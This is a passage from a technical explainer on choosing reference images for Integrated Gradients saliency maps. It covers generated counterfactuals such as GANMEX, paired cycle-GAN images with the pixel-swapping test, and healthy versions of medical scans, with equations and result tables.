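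MNIST makes the check especially hard to interpret because a picture of one digit on an empty background has nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It combined several objects in one picture and trained models to classify by one of them, such as a digit or the shape beside it. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from the maps of a random model. Comparing a trained digit classifier with a trained shape classifier would be a fairer test for GANMEX than using random weights. The references should change the digit for the first classifier and the shape for the second, which noise alone couldn't cause.

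### Many classes and the generator's own influence

The GANMEX experiments used at most ten classes, and CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images for each. Shih and colleagues say that the quality of the references depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, image size and the difficulty of the task. They leave large numbers of classes as an open problem. A generator for ten classes has to learn 90 translations between classes, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 999,000. Each new classifier also needs a new generator, even for the same images.

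Another limit is that the attribution map partly reflects the generator. Shih and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that uses a pre-trained generator to fill in masked parts of an image. GANMEX trains its generator with the classifier being explained, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the discriminator and the similarity term also shape the reference.

Some of the generator's mistakes affect the map more than others. If it adds leaves behind the orange and the classifier ignores leaves, the gradients there are zero and IG gives the leaves no attribution. But IG also gives no attribution to anything the generator fails to change, even if the classifier uses it. The similarity term encourages this second mistake by rewarding the generator for changing as little as possible. Once changing one feature is enough to move the image into the target class,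 training gives the generator little incentive to change another, even if the classifier relies on both.

Later methods have mostly replaced the GAN with newer image generators. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, for example, generates references with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes how such a model can produce a counterfactual image by adding noise to the input, then removing it while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the target class. During this process the classifier has to work on very noisy images, where its gradients may again produce adversarial changes. One earlier method addressed this by adding a second classifier trained to resist attacks, but the paper found that the second classifier influenced the images.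 A reference made this way would therefore partly reflect the second classifier as well as the one being explained.

Goldwasser and Hooker change a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. Their search works like an adversarial attack but stays within a low-dimensional set of images, which is meant to keep the result realistic. They designed it to work with new image generators as they appear.

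A generator can supply the path as well as the reference. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which trains a GAN together with the classifier and edits the input until the classifier's output is close to zero. It then moves from the reference to the input through the GAN's compressed representation, so that the images in between should look more natural than double exposures. With $m$ such images $x^{(k)}$, the attribution is

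$$\mathrm{LIG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{m}(x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

This formula takes gradients from a curved path but multiplies them by the difference factor of the straight line, so the attributions needn't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's change over that step of the path instead would restore completeness.

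## Paired images and the pixel-swapping test

GANMEX trains its generator together with the classifier, so the generator can end up producing images that merely fool that classifier. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) train their generator without the classifier, which they use only afterwards to accept or reject each finished image. An accepted image serves as the reference for IG and several other methods. It also allows a new test, in which pixels are moved from the real image into its generated partner.

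### Making the pairs

The generator is a cycle-GAN, which learns to translate images between two classes in both directions from two unpaired sets of images. Like StarGAN, it trains against a discriminator and must learn to undo its own translations.

To keep changes to the input small, Eckstein and colleagues rely on a network design that can easily learn to copy its input. They add no penalty for moving away from the input. They argue that such a penalty forces a compromise with the goal of changing the class, as the weight $\lambda$ did in the fruit example.

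Let $x_R$ be a real image of class $i$ and $x_C$ its translation into class $j$. The pair stays in the dataset only if the classifier assigns $x_C$ a probability of at least 0.8 for class $j$. Most of the differences between the two images should then affect the classifier's output, while pose, lighting and background stay the same.

IG runs along the straight line between the two images:

$$\text{D-IG}_k = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\big(x_R + \alpha(x_C - x_R)\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha .$$

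Eckstein and colleagues call the translated image the reference, but the path in this formula starts at the real image, and the gradient is that of class $j$'s score. With two classes, reversing the path and using class $i$'s score gives the same map. Reversing the path flips the sign of the difference factor, and switching classes flips the sign of the gradient because the two probabilities sum to 1, so the sign changes cancel. With more classes the maps can differ, because probability can also move to or from a third class. A later web page by the same group, Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, starts the path at the generated image and uses the score of the real image's class.

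### Swapping pixels

The test asks how much of the real image we must copy into its partner before the classifier changes its answer back:

1. Choose a threshold on the attribution map. The pixels above it form a mask $m$, equal to 1 inside and 0 outside.
2. Copy the real pixels inside the mask into the translated image, which gives the hybrid $x_H = m\,x_R + (1-m)\,x_C$.
3. Record how far the score of the original class has recovered, $f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)$.
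4. Repeat with lower thresholds until the mask covers the whole picture, and plot the recovery against the mask's share of the picture.

The DAC score, named after the method, is the area under this curve, averaged over images and pairs of classes. A map that highlights a tiny decisive region scores close to 1. Randomly ranked pixels score around 0.5, because the class score tends to rise roughly in proportion to the mask's size. Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in the mask and blur its edge to hide the seams, so the procedure copies soft-edged patches instead of scattered pixels.

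An ordinary ablation test replaces the top-ranked pixels with black or grey. The classifier was not trained on pictures with such holes, so its score may fall because the pixels mattered or only because the picture looks strange. The pixel-swapping test puts plausible content in the same place, and it starts and ends with images the classifier recognises. The hybrids in between can still look odd, with half of one shape joined to half of another, but they differ less from the training images than a picture full of holes does.

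Swapping pixels can also test whether a missing feature is evidence for a class. Blanking out pixels can't test the absence of a stroke, because there is nothing to remove. But if the translated digit has gained that stroke, copying the empty patch from the real image removes it, and the test measures the effect on the classifier's output.

### Four datasets

The handwritten digits come from MNIST. The synapse images are electron micrographs, 128 pixels wide, of junctions between nerve cells in the fruit fly brain. Their classes are six neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry the signal across the junction, and the labels come from antibody staining. A neural network can identify the transmitter from such an image with high accuracy, but human experts can't.

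Eckstein and colleagues created the other two sets themselves. In Disc-A, each picture contains one to six triangles, and the class is whether their number is odd or even. In Disc-B, each picture contains two of three shapes (triangle, square and disc), and the class is the missing shape.

The table gives DAC scores for VGG networks, an older design. The "pixel difference" map ranks pixels by how much the two images differ, without using the classifier. "Difference × one gradient" multiplies that difference by the gradient at the translated image alone, without a path.

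| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| IG, standard reference | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| IG, translated image | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Pixel difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Difference × one gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, translated image | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

IG does better with the translated image on every dataset. The gain is small on MNIST (0.06) and very large on Disc-B (0.43), where IG with the standard reference does no better than chance.

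### A class defined by a missing shape

A Disc-B picture with only a triangle and a square has the class "no disc". From an all-zero reference, IG can highlight the two shapes but hardly any of the dark background, though the class depends on the absence of a disc. Eckstein and colleagues say that standard maps often highlight every object in such pictures.

That map is a fair answer to "why no disc?" because the triangle and the square together show which shape is missing. It fails the swapping test because the test compares two named classes. If the partner belongs to "no triangle" and shows a disc and a square, the square is in both pictures, so copying it back changes nothing and only exchanging the triangle and the disc matters. Nothing about the standard reference makes IG rank the triangle above the square. If the generator draws the disc somewhere else, the mask must also cover a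 patch that is empty in the real picture, where the standard map has almost no attribution.

With a ResNet, another older design, IG scored 0.98 on Disc-B from the translated image but 0.26 from the standard reference, well below the 0.47 of a random ranking. GradCAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients and uses no reference image, scored 0.80 with the VGG network and 0.86 with the ResNet. A map made from a single image can therefore score well even when a shape is missing, and much of IG's low score comes from its blank reference.

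Disc-A poses a different problem. Adding or removing any one triangle turns an odd number into an even number, so no triangle is more important than the others. A translated partner changes one particular triangle. The map then highlights that triangle and scores well, even though the generator determined which triangle changed.

### What the path adds to the pixel difference

IG multiplies the pixel difference by the classifier's accumulated gradient, so comparing IG with the pixel difference alone shows what the gradient contributes. On MNIST and the two shape sets, the gradient contributes nothing measurable. The generator changes so little in these simple images that almost every changed pixel is relevant, so subtracting one image from the other already gives a good map.

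On the synapse images, IG scores 0.75 and the pixel difference alone scores 0.63. Electron micrographs are full of grey texture, and a generator that redraws them changes many pixels that the classifier ignores. The accumulated gradient can give those pixels little weight. IG gains 0.19 points over its standard version, and the pixel difference alone would account for 0.07 of them.

A single gradient at the translated image hardly helps, scoring 0.65. It describes the classifier only at the end of the path, but the predicted class changes somewhere along it, which may be why averaging gradients over the path does better. DeepLIFT, which doesn't use a path, does better still. The synapse result therefore favours using the classifier's internals over subtracting the images, but it doesn't show that path integration is the best way to use them. Pixel differences are also competitive with gradient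 maps on medical images, where the paired image is a healthy version of the scan.

### A test that favours paired maps

The pixel difference beats IG with the standard reference on all four datasets, even though its only information about the classifier comes from the filter that accepted the pair. This is a reason to interpret the gap between the two versions of IG cautiously. Swapping a pixel that is identical in both images can't change the score. A map made from the pair automatically gives such pixels zero attribution, but they may take up much of the mask when the map is made from the real image alone.

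The fruit classifier shows the effect with two features. Let the real image be the ideal apple, $(r, c) = (1, 1)$, and its partner the ideal orange, $(1, 0)$. Their apple probabilities are 1 and 0. Copying redness back restores the apple at once, and copying roundness does nothing. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives these areas:

- redness first: $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$
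- roundness first: $0 + \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.25$

IG from the orange gives $(0, 4)$, which ranks redness first and scores 0.75. IG from black gives $(2, 2)$, a tie, so its expected score is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking. The attribution $(2, 2)$ correctly describes how the apple score rises from black, but it scores lower because the test compares only apple and orange.

Like the paired maps, the test also misses anything the generator leaves unchanged, because swapping identical pixels has no effect. A high DAC score shows that the highlighted changes are enough to restore the class, but it doesn't rule out that the classifier also uses other features.

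For these reasons, the test is more useful for ranking maps made from the same pair, such as the IG and DeepLIFT maps for the synapses, than for choosing between a translated and a blank reference. A fairer comparison of the two references would first limit the standard map to the pixels that differ between the paired images.

### Cost and discarded images

Each pair of classes needs its own cycle-GAN, which took about five days to train on one graphics processor. MNIST needed 45 cycle-GANs, the synapses 15 and the shape sets 4, for a total of about 320 processor-days. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 499,500 cycle-GANs and, at the same rate, more than 6,800 processor-years. Shih and colleagues instead trained a single generator for all ten CIFAR10 classes in a day. The two classes in a pair must also look fairly similar, because a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree in any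 useful way.

Some translations fail the 0.8 filter, and those inputs get no explanation. Eckstein and colleagues accept this because they want to learn what separates the classes, but the method can't be used by anyone who must explain every prediction. The images that pass may also be a biased sample, and GANs often learn only a few of the ways images of a class can vary.

### From maps to measurements on real synapses

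*Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments to six datasets and reported that its maps improved on similar counterfactual methods. The code page, *DAPI*, lists photographs of horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter scenes among the additions. The classes in each pair look similar, which suits a cycle-GAN.

The strongest evidence for the approach came later and doesn't use the DAC score. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a classifier that correctly identified the transmitter for 87% of individual synapses. They wanted to know which image features it used. Maps made from single images highlighted areas too large and variable to interpret, so they translated the synapse images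 from one transmitter class to another and found the smallest patches that determined the classification. For this they used the DeepLIFT variant, which had also done best on synapses in 2021.

Comparing the paired images revealed at least one distinguishing feature for every two transmitters. A feature was kept only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For instance, translating a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine one brightened the cleft (the gap between the two cells), and the reverse translation darkened it. A heat map alone would have marked the cleft without showing that its brightness mattered. Some differences, such as the size of the vesicles that store the transmitter, were smaller than a pixel and would be nearly impossible to spot between unrelated images.

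The group then checked the features on 222 real images of synapses that use GABA, acetylcholine or glutamate. Annotators outlined the structures without knowing the predicted transmitter. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than the other two types, glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses, and glutamate synapses had darker T-bars (structures at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses. The vesicle result is the least secure because its statistical test treats thousands of vesicles from about 200 synapses as independent measurements.

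This check tests whether the generator invented the differences, which swapping scores can't determine. Real synapses differ in the same ways, at least for these three transmitters, and the swaps show that the classifier responds to the patches containing those differences. The swaps don't show that the classifier relies on cleft brightness specifically, because a patch can contain several changes at once.

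### QuAC

The group's newer method, dated December 2024 in Funke Lab's *QuAC*, addresses several of the earlier limits. A single StarGAN translates between all the classes, so the number of generators no longer grows with the number of class pairs. If the classifier doesn't assign the first translation of an image to the target class, the generator can produce another, which should leave fewer images without an explanation.

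QuAC also reverses the swap. It cuts the patch highlighted by IG out of the generated image and pastes it into the real one, trying 100 thresholds to find a small patch with a large effect. The resulting counterfactual image has fewer unnecessary changes than the generated one. In one example, the generator had needlessly redrawn a cell membrane, and the mask left that change out.

Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results* describes how the software runs several attribution methods, keeps the best-scoring method for each image and sorts the images by score. This is a sensible way to find features worth investigating. But the top scores are a poor guide to how well the methods explain a typical prediction, because the software has selected them twice, once among methods and once among images.

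Funke Lab has also used QuAC to study a systematic classifier error. Kenyon cells, neurons involved in the fly's sense of smell, release acetylcholine, but the classifier overwhelmingly labels their synapses as dopamine. The researchers translated these images to acetylcholine and annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring explanations. Three of the common changes matched differences they had already found between correctly classified dopamine and acetylcholine synapses. They concluded that Kenyon cell synapses do look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data.

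Some of that agreement may come from the generator, which could apply the same learned changes to any image it converts to acetylcholine. Researchers can test one of the features, cleft length, independently because a longer cleft goes with more receiving cells. They can count those cells for Kenyon synapses and for the training data in the existing wiring map of the fly brain, without using the generator or the classifier. Funke Lab proposes this count as a next step.

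## Healthy versions of medical images as references

The most useful reference for a sick patient's scan is often a healthy scan of the same patient. A doctor who asks why a classifier reported a collapsed lung usually wants to know how this chest differs from a normal one, and another patient's X-ray would also differ in the ribs and heart. Nobody has a healthy scan of the same patient taken at the same moment, so a generator has to make one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, which Geiger, Wagner and colleagues first posted in August 2025, tests such references for IG on swallowing tests, chest X-rays and brain scans.

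### Diseases that show as missing signal

The swallowing test, high-resolution manometry, uses a catheter with pressure sensors to record the pressure in the oesophagus during a swallow. In the resulting image, higher pixel values mean higher pressure. A healthy swallow produces a strong pressure wave. In several diseases the wave is weak or absent, so the pixels that matter for the diagnosis are close to zero.

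Where the disease appears as near-black pixels, a black reference has almost the same values, so the difference factor nearly vanishes and those pixels receive little attribution. The killer whale example has the same problem, but here the diagnosis depends on these pixels.

Blurring doesn't help much either, because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. In the middle of a wide area of missing pressure, the neighbours are low too, so the blurred copy still shows a failed swallow.

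A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, poses a similar problem on a chest X-ray. Air, which appears black on an X-ray, collects between the lung and the chest wall, so the evidence of disease is a dark region without the usual lung markings.

Geiger and colleagues propose a different idea of absence for such cases, called semantic missingness. The reference should lack the disease, whether that means removing a bright tumour or restoring a missing pressure wave. It must also get a low disease score from the classifier, look like a realistic scan, and stay close to the input. GANMEX sets almost the same requirements for an image of a named class, which here would be "healthy".

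### Two generators

The first generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. For the manometry and brain images, the code has 512 numbers, while the picture has 262,144 pixels. Write $E$ for the compressing half, $D$ for the rebuilding half and $z$ for the code. The healthy version is $D(z^*)$, where

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F(D(z)),\, \text{healthy}\big) + \lambda\, \|x - D(z)\|^2 \Big].$$

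The first term is the classifier's error if the correct answer were "healthy", and the second keeps the result close to the input.

In the experiments, however, Geiger and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero. They start the search at the input's code, $E(x)$, and change the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the image is healthy, or for at most 50 steps. How close the reference stays to the input then depends on starting nearby and stopping early.

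Like the adversarial attacks behind BIG, this search follows the classifier's own gradients. The autoencoder limits the images the search can produce, which makes invisible perturbations harder to create but doesn't rule them out. Compression also makes the rebuilt image $D(E(x))$ differ from the scan before the search begins, typically in fine texture, so the difference factor is nonzero across the whole picture.

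The second generator is a diffusion model, trained on scans with their healthy or diseased labels. It never consults the classifier that IG will explain. Instead, the label "healthy" steers it as it removes the noise added to the scan. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no label}} + s\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{healthy}} - \epsilon_{\text{no label}}\big).$$

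Geiger and colleagues set the factor $s$ to 15 for manometry and 7 for brain scans and chest X-rays. The amount of noise also matters, because with more noise the model can change more of the anatomy along with the disease. They used 70% of the full noise schedule for manometry and brain scans but only 20% for chest X-rays.

They then blend the result with the original scan, keeping the strongest changes and moving the weaker ones back towards the original. This removes small accidental edits. It also shrinks the difference factor wherever the generator changed little, so some of the final map's tidiness comes from the blending and would appear with any classifier.

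The autoencoders took about half an hour to an hour to train on one graphics processor, and the diffusion models took 11 to 41 hours. Both took under three seconds on average to make one healthy version.

### Testing the two propositions

Geiger and colleagues support their references with two mathematical results. The first concerns a perfect healthy version $x^*$, which they define by three properties. Its prediction is neutral, it equals the input outside a minimal set $S$ of causal pixels, and the change in the prediction depends only on the pixels in $S$. Proposition 1 then states that

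$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x^*) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x^*) = f(x) - f(x^*).$$

Both parts are correct, but neither depends on anything medical. A pixel that matches the reference gets zero attribution because its attribution is multiplied by its difference from the reference, and the attributions sum to the change in the model's output because the method satisfies completeness. If the reference were the same brain scan with one corner repainted, every pixel outside that corner would also get zero attribution. The only medical assumption is that the edited pixels are the ones that cause the prediction.

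The fruit classifier shows that this assumption doesn't always determine a single reference. If an apple score of 0 counts as neutral, the ideal orange and the ideal pepper both satisfy the definition, because each differs from the ideal apple in one feature. But they give opposite explanations. A diagnosis that requires two signs together would have the same problem, because restoring either sign to normal would rule out the diagnosis.

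Proposition 2 deals with imperfect references. Assume that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that no pixel's gradient ever exceeds $G$ in size. For any reference $b$,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x, b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, x^*)\| \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\|x - x^*\| + G\Big)\,\|b - x^*\|.$$

The proof splits the error into two parts. Moving the reference changes the accumulated gradient, by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|b - x^*\|$, and it changes the difference factor, by $b - x^*$ itself. (A ReLU network has gradients that jump, so the first assumption fails for it.)

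The inequality limits how wrong a map can be. A reference closer to the perfect one has a lower limit, but its actual error can still be larger. In the fruit classifier, let the perfect reference be the ideal orange at $(1, 0)$, so that the correct attributions for the apple score are $(0, 4)$, and compare two substitutes:

- The orange at $(1, 0.25)$ is 0.25 away. IG gives $(0, 3)$, an error of 1.
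- The orange at $(0.7, 0)$ is 0.3 away. IG gives $(0.6, 3.4)$, an error of about 0.85.

The closer reference gives the worse map because the apple's attributions depend more on the reference's redness than on its roundness. A reference for a scan with a quarter of a million pixels can be wrong in many more directions, and Euclidean distance weights them all equally.

A synthetic experiment supports Proposition 2 better than the inequality does. Geiger and colleagues pasted a tumour-shaped object into half of their healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to detect it, so the original of each altered scan was its exact healthy version. As they moved the reference gradually from this exact version through the generated ones to a black image, the maps gradually got worse on all three of their scores.

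Some of this decline was unavoidable. The scores compare the map with the outline of the pasted object. The exact reference differs from the image only within that outline, so nothing outside it can receive attribution, whatever the classifier does. Less exact references also differ from the image elsewhere. In a second experiment, adding noise to the generated references made the maps worse on all three real datasets. Some of that decline was also unavoidable, because noise makes the difference factor nonzero everywhere.

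### Is a healthy image neutral?

The definition of a perfect reference asks for a neutral prediction, but a confident "healthy" isn't neutral. For a classifier with two classes, consider the disease logit minus the healthy logit. It is 0 when the classifier is undecided. At 99% confidence in "healthy", where the autoencoder search stops, it is

$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -4.6.$$

If the classifier is 99% confident that the input is diseased, the difference at the input is $+4.6$. The attributions for this output then add up to 9.2, and half of that total comes from the part of the path where the classifier still labels the image healthy. Raising the stopping point to 99.9% would add 2.3 to the total, even though the patient's scan is unchanged.

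On its own, a disease logit of 0 can't mean "no evidence", because adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The disease logit can also fall well below zero on a healthy scan. With the disease probability as the output, the healthy reference scores about 0.01, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by absence. But that probability barely changes along the parts of the path where the classifier is confident that the disease is present or absent.

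In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, a counterfactual image must change the classifier's output from positive to negative, while a reference for IG must bring it close to zero. By that definition, a neutral scan would be one near the classifier's decision boundary, perhaps a mildly diseased one.

A healthy reference is therefore better understood as an image from another class. It helps explain why the classifier chose diseased over healthy, which is often what a clinician wants to know. But the manometry classes describe different strengths of contraction, and a healthy swallow is the wrong reference when a doctor needs to know why the classifier chose an absent contraction over a weak one.

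### Attribution outside the diseased region

Each dataset comes with outlines of the diseased region. Geiger and colleagues computed the share of attribution that falls outside the outline, where lower is better. They used only correctly classified images of patients with the disease: 80 manometry images, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans. The first four rows of the table use IG.

| Reference or method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
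|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Maps averaged over 50 real healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| IG2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Input minus the autoencoder's healthy version | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The generated references do best on all three datasets. Their largest gain over a black reference is on manometry, where missing signal matters most. On chest X-rays, even the best reference leaves 85% of the attribution outside the outline. A pneumothorax may occupy a small part of the image, so this can still be far better than chance, but a radiologist would see most of the highlighting in the wrong place.

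Simple references score close to generated ones in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, which has the same scores for black, a blurred reference scored 0.87 on chest X-rays and a white one scored 0.90. The blurred reference thus did slightly better than the autoencoder's healthy version. On another measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, white had the highest score on chest X-rays, at 0.83. On brain scans, black scored 0.93 and the best generated reference scored 0.94.

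Much of this fits the difference factor. White contrasts with the dark air of a collapsed lung, and black contrasts with tumours, which are mostly bright in these scans. Manometry fits less well, because white (0.88) did worse than black there even though the disease shows as low values. This is probably because white contrasts with every area of low values, healthy or not. A fixed colour works when the disease has the opposite brightness and little else in the image does, and a user has to know that in advance.

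Using real healthy images as references tests the effect of the reference's class alone, because they are realistic and come from the right class but show other patients. Averaging over them did no better than a black reference on chest X-rays and clearly worse on brain scans. In the earlier version, Expected Gradients scored 0.82, 0.92 and 0.75 with randomly drawn training images, healthy or not, practically the same as with healthy images alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from matching the patient.

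To test how healthy the generated versions are, Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each set of images lies from real healthy scans. Lower values mean the images are more similar to the healthy scans.

| Compared with real healthy scans | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real healthy scans | 51.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |
| Real diseased scans | 1038.2 | 414.1 | 1239.8 |
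| Diffusion references | 599.1 | 348.0 | 813.7 |
| Autoencoder references | 443.2 | 388.1 | 291.1 |

On chest X-rays, the autoencoder's references are hardly closer to healthy scans than the diseased scans are, yet they reduced the attribution outside the outline. On brain scans, the autoencoder's references are far closer to healthy scans than the diffusion references are, but the two kinds produced almost identical scores. Closeness to healthy scans, as measured by the classifier, therefore poorly predicts the overlap score. This measure may also favor the autoencoder, because the autoencoder's search uses the same classifier.

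### The raw difference as an explanation

Some researchers skip the gradients and present the healthy version, or its difference from the input, as the explanation. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, by Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, uses an autoencoder to generate altered chest X-rays. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) subtracts a GAN-generated counterpart from scans of tuberculosis and brain tumours. He objects that maps based on a classifier show only the smallest set of features the classifier needs, while a radiologist wants to see every abnormality.

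That is a reasonable aim, but a difference map shows what the generator associates with disease, not what the classifier uses. If the same generator makes the healthy image, a classifier that detects tuberculosis from one spot in the upper lung gets the same map as a classifier that uses both lungs.

Difference maps also include everything the generator changed by accident. In the autoencoder's chest X-rays, the average pixel changed 1.7 times as much inside the outline as outside it. Suppose the outline covers 5% of the picture. The share of the total change that lies outside is then

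$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 1.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.92.$$

A generator can change the right place more heavily than the rest of the image and still make most of its changes elsewhere. IG's accumulated gradient helps here, as it did on Eckstein and colleagues' synapse images. On the brain scans, it cut the share outside the outline from 0.89 to 0.61. The raw difference was clearly worse on every result except a precision-based overlap score on manometry.

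### Latent Integrated Gradients

The idea of a healthy reference for IG is older than these experiments. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN with two input codes, $z_1$ for the patient's anatomy and $z_2$ for the disease. During training, $z_2 = 0$ always stands for a healthy image and any other $z_2$ for a diseased one. They used a fixed copy of the classifier to check that it detects the disease only in the diseased images. This separates the two codes, so the ribs and skull stay in place when only $z_2$ changes.

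To explain a real scan, the method works backwards. It searches for the codes whose generated image $G(z_1, z_2)$ best matches the scan's pixels and the classifier's output on it. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives the healthy version. Written with these codes, medXGAN's attribution formula, called Latent Integrated Gradients, is

$$\mathrm{LIG}(x) = \big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big] \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha .$$

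As $\alpha$ grows, the disease develops while the rest of the body stays the same. On brain scans, the resulting maps gave attribution to about a fifth as many pixels as IG maps made from a black image. This measures how compact a map is, not whether it marks the right pixels. The images on the path may also be easier to classify than real ones. The tumour classifier was right on 85.2% of real scans and 99.2% of generated ones, and a COVID-19 classifier was right on 75.0% of real X-rays and 93.7% of generated ones. The generator seems to produce the features that the classifier associates with the disease, with few of the ambiguous cases seen in real patients.

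Geiger and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the scan $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula. Every image on the path is synthetic, including the last one, so the map explains the classifier's response to a reconstruction of the patient. If the reconstruction misses a small lesion, the map can't show it. Dravid and colleagues themselves show two such failures, on an X-ray and a brain scan that were zoomed in much further than most of the training images. IG from a generated healthy reference avoids the problem because its path ends at the real scan, but the path passes through blended images.

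Geiger and colleagues report that their references beat Latent Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, but they tested a modified version of that method. It used their autoencoder instead of the GAN and interpolated between the two reconstructed images in a straight line, pixel by pixel. The comparison shows how replacing the scan with a reconstruction worsens the results, but it doesn't test a path through a generator's codes, which was medXGAN's main idea. A better generator could also weaken the objection to using reconstructions. *Global Counterfactual Directions* uses a diffusion autoencoder, which can reconstruct images very accurately, and applies its method to chest X-rays and other images.

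*Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell and Seisenberger, 2023) applies the approach to medical records instead of images. Geiger and colleagues included this method in their comparison and again report better overlap with the outlines when using their own references.

### A mark that both images share

A map gets a high score on all these overlap measures when it highlights what a doctor outlined, but the classifier may have learned something else. Dravid and colleagues cite evidence that many COVID-19 classifiers were trained on biased datasets and lost much of their accuracy on X-rays from other sources.

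Suppose most of the diseased X-rays in a training set came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small bright mark in the corner. A classifier might add 2 points to its score for the lesion and 3 for the mark, for a total of 5. If a generator removes the lesion but leaves the mark, the resulting reference scores 3. IG then attributes 2 to the lesion and 0 to the mark. This map gets a perfect overlap score because all the attribution falls inside the doctor's outline, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the mark. With a black reference, IG attributes 2 to the lesion and 3 to the mark, which does show the problem, but the overlap score is poor because 60% of the attribution falls outside the outline.

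The diffusion model would probably leave the mark in place, because it has no information about what the classifier uses and blending restores anything it changed only slightly. The autoencoder search continues until the classifier is confident that the scan is healthy, so it may have to erase the mark. The mark would then receive attribution, and the overlap score would count this correct finding as an error.

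Geiger and colleagues set ablation tests aside after a control experiment, arguing that such tests may find the pixels that matter to the classifier without showing whether those pixels make medical sense. Dravid and colleagues, by contrast, describe their maps as showing the classifier's reasoning, including its biases and errors. For someone checking a classifier before it is used on patients, Dravid and colleagues' aim is more important.

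The user should also check the classifier's score for the healthy version, because by completeness the attributions explain only the difference between the two images' scores. This check catches the fault in the example. If the disease is gone from the picture and the classifier still predicts it, something that both images share is responsible.

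## References that belong to no class or to the input's own region

The original IG paper advises using a reference image that shows nothing at all. Images from another class don't meet this standard, since a healthy scan still shows ribs and a heart, and an orange on a kitchen table is still a picture of a fruit. Some researchers keep the paper's aim but look for an image that the classifier doesn't clearly assign to any class. Others doubt that the path should start so far from the input, and start it from images that the classifier treats much like the input.

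### A near-zero score and no signal

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a reference. First, the explained class should score near zero at the reference. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so if $f(x')$ is close to zero, they add up to roughly $f(x)$, and a reader can treat them as shares of the input's score without mentioning the reference. Second, the reference should carry no signal, so that whatever appears in the map is a property of the input. A black image meets this condition, and in their view so does random noise, though black may show edges more cleanly.

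An image of an orange, used as the reference for an image of an apple, meets the first condition but breaks the second by design. The orange image's contents determine which parts of the apple get attribution. In Bach and colleagues' comparison of a handwritten 2 with a 6, the highlighted empty area helps show how the two digits differ, but it would baffle someone asking what in the picture looks like a 2.

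One of the original examples, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, shows why a map of the input alone is attractive. With a black reference, IG highlighted a few small spots that look like lesions, with positive attribution around their edges and negative attribution inside. An eye specialist can check those spots against the photograph, but if the reference were a healthy retina, the specialist would need to see that image too.

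Sundararajan and colleagues also say that the prediction at the reference should be neutral, which isn't always compatible with a near-zero score. A completely undecided classifier gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001, which is both neutral and near zero. With only two classes, it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the classes are diseased and healthy scans, a disease probability near zero means the classifier is almost certain the scan is healthy, so any reference with a near-zero disease score, even a black image, lies deep in the healthy class's decision region.

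### An image that leaves the classifier undecided

A black image carries no signal for a person, but a classifier that sorts black pictures from white ones would find it very informative. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, therefore defines the reference by the classifier's own response:

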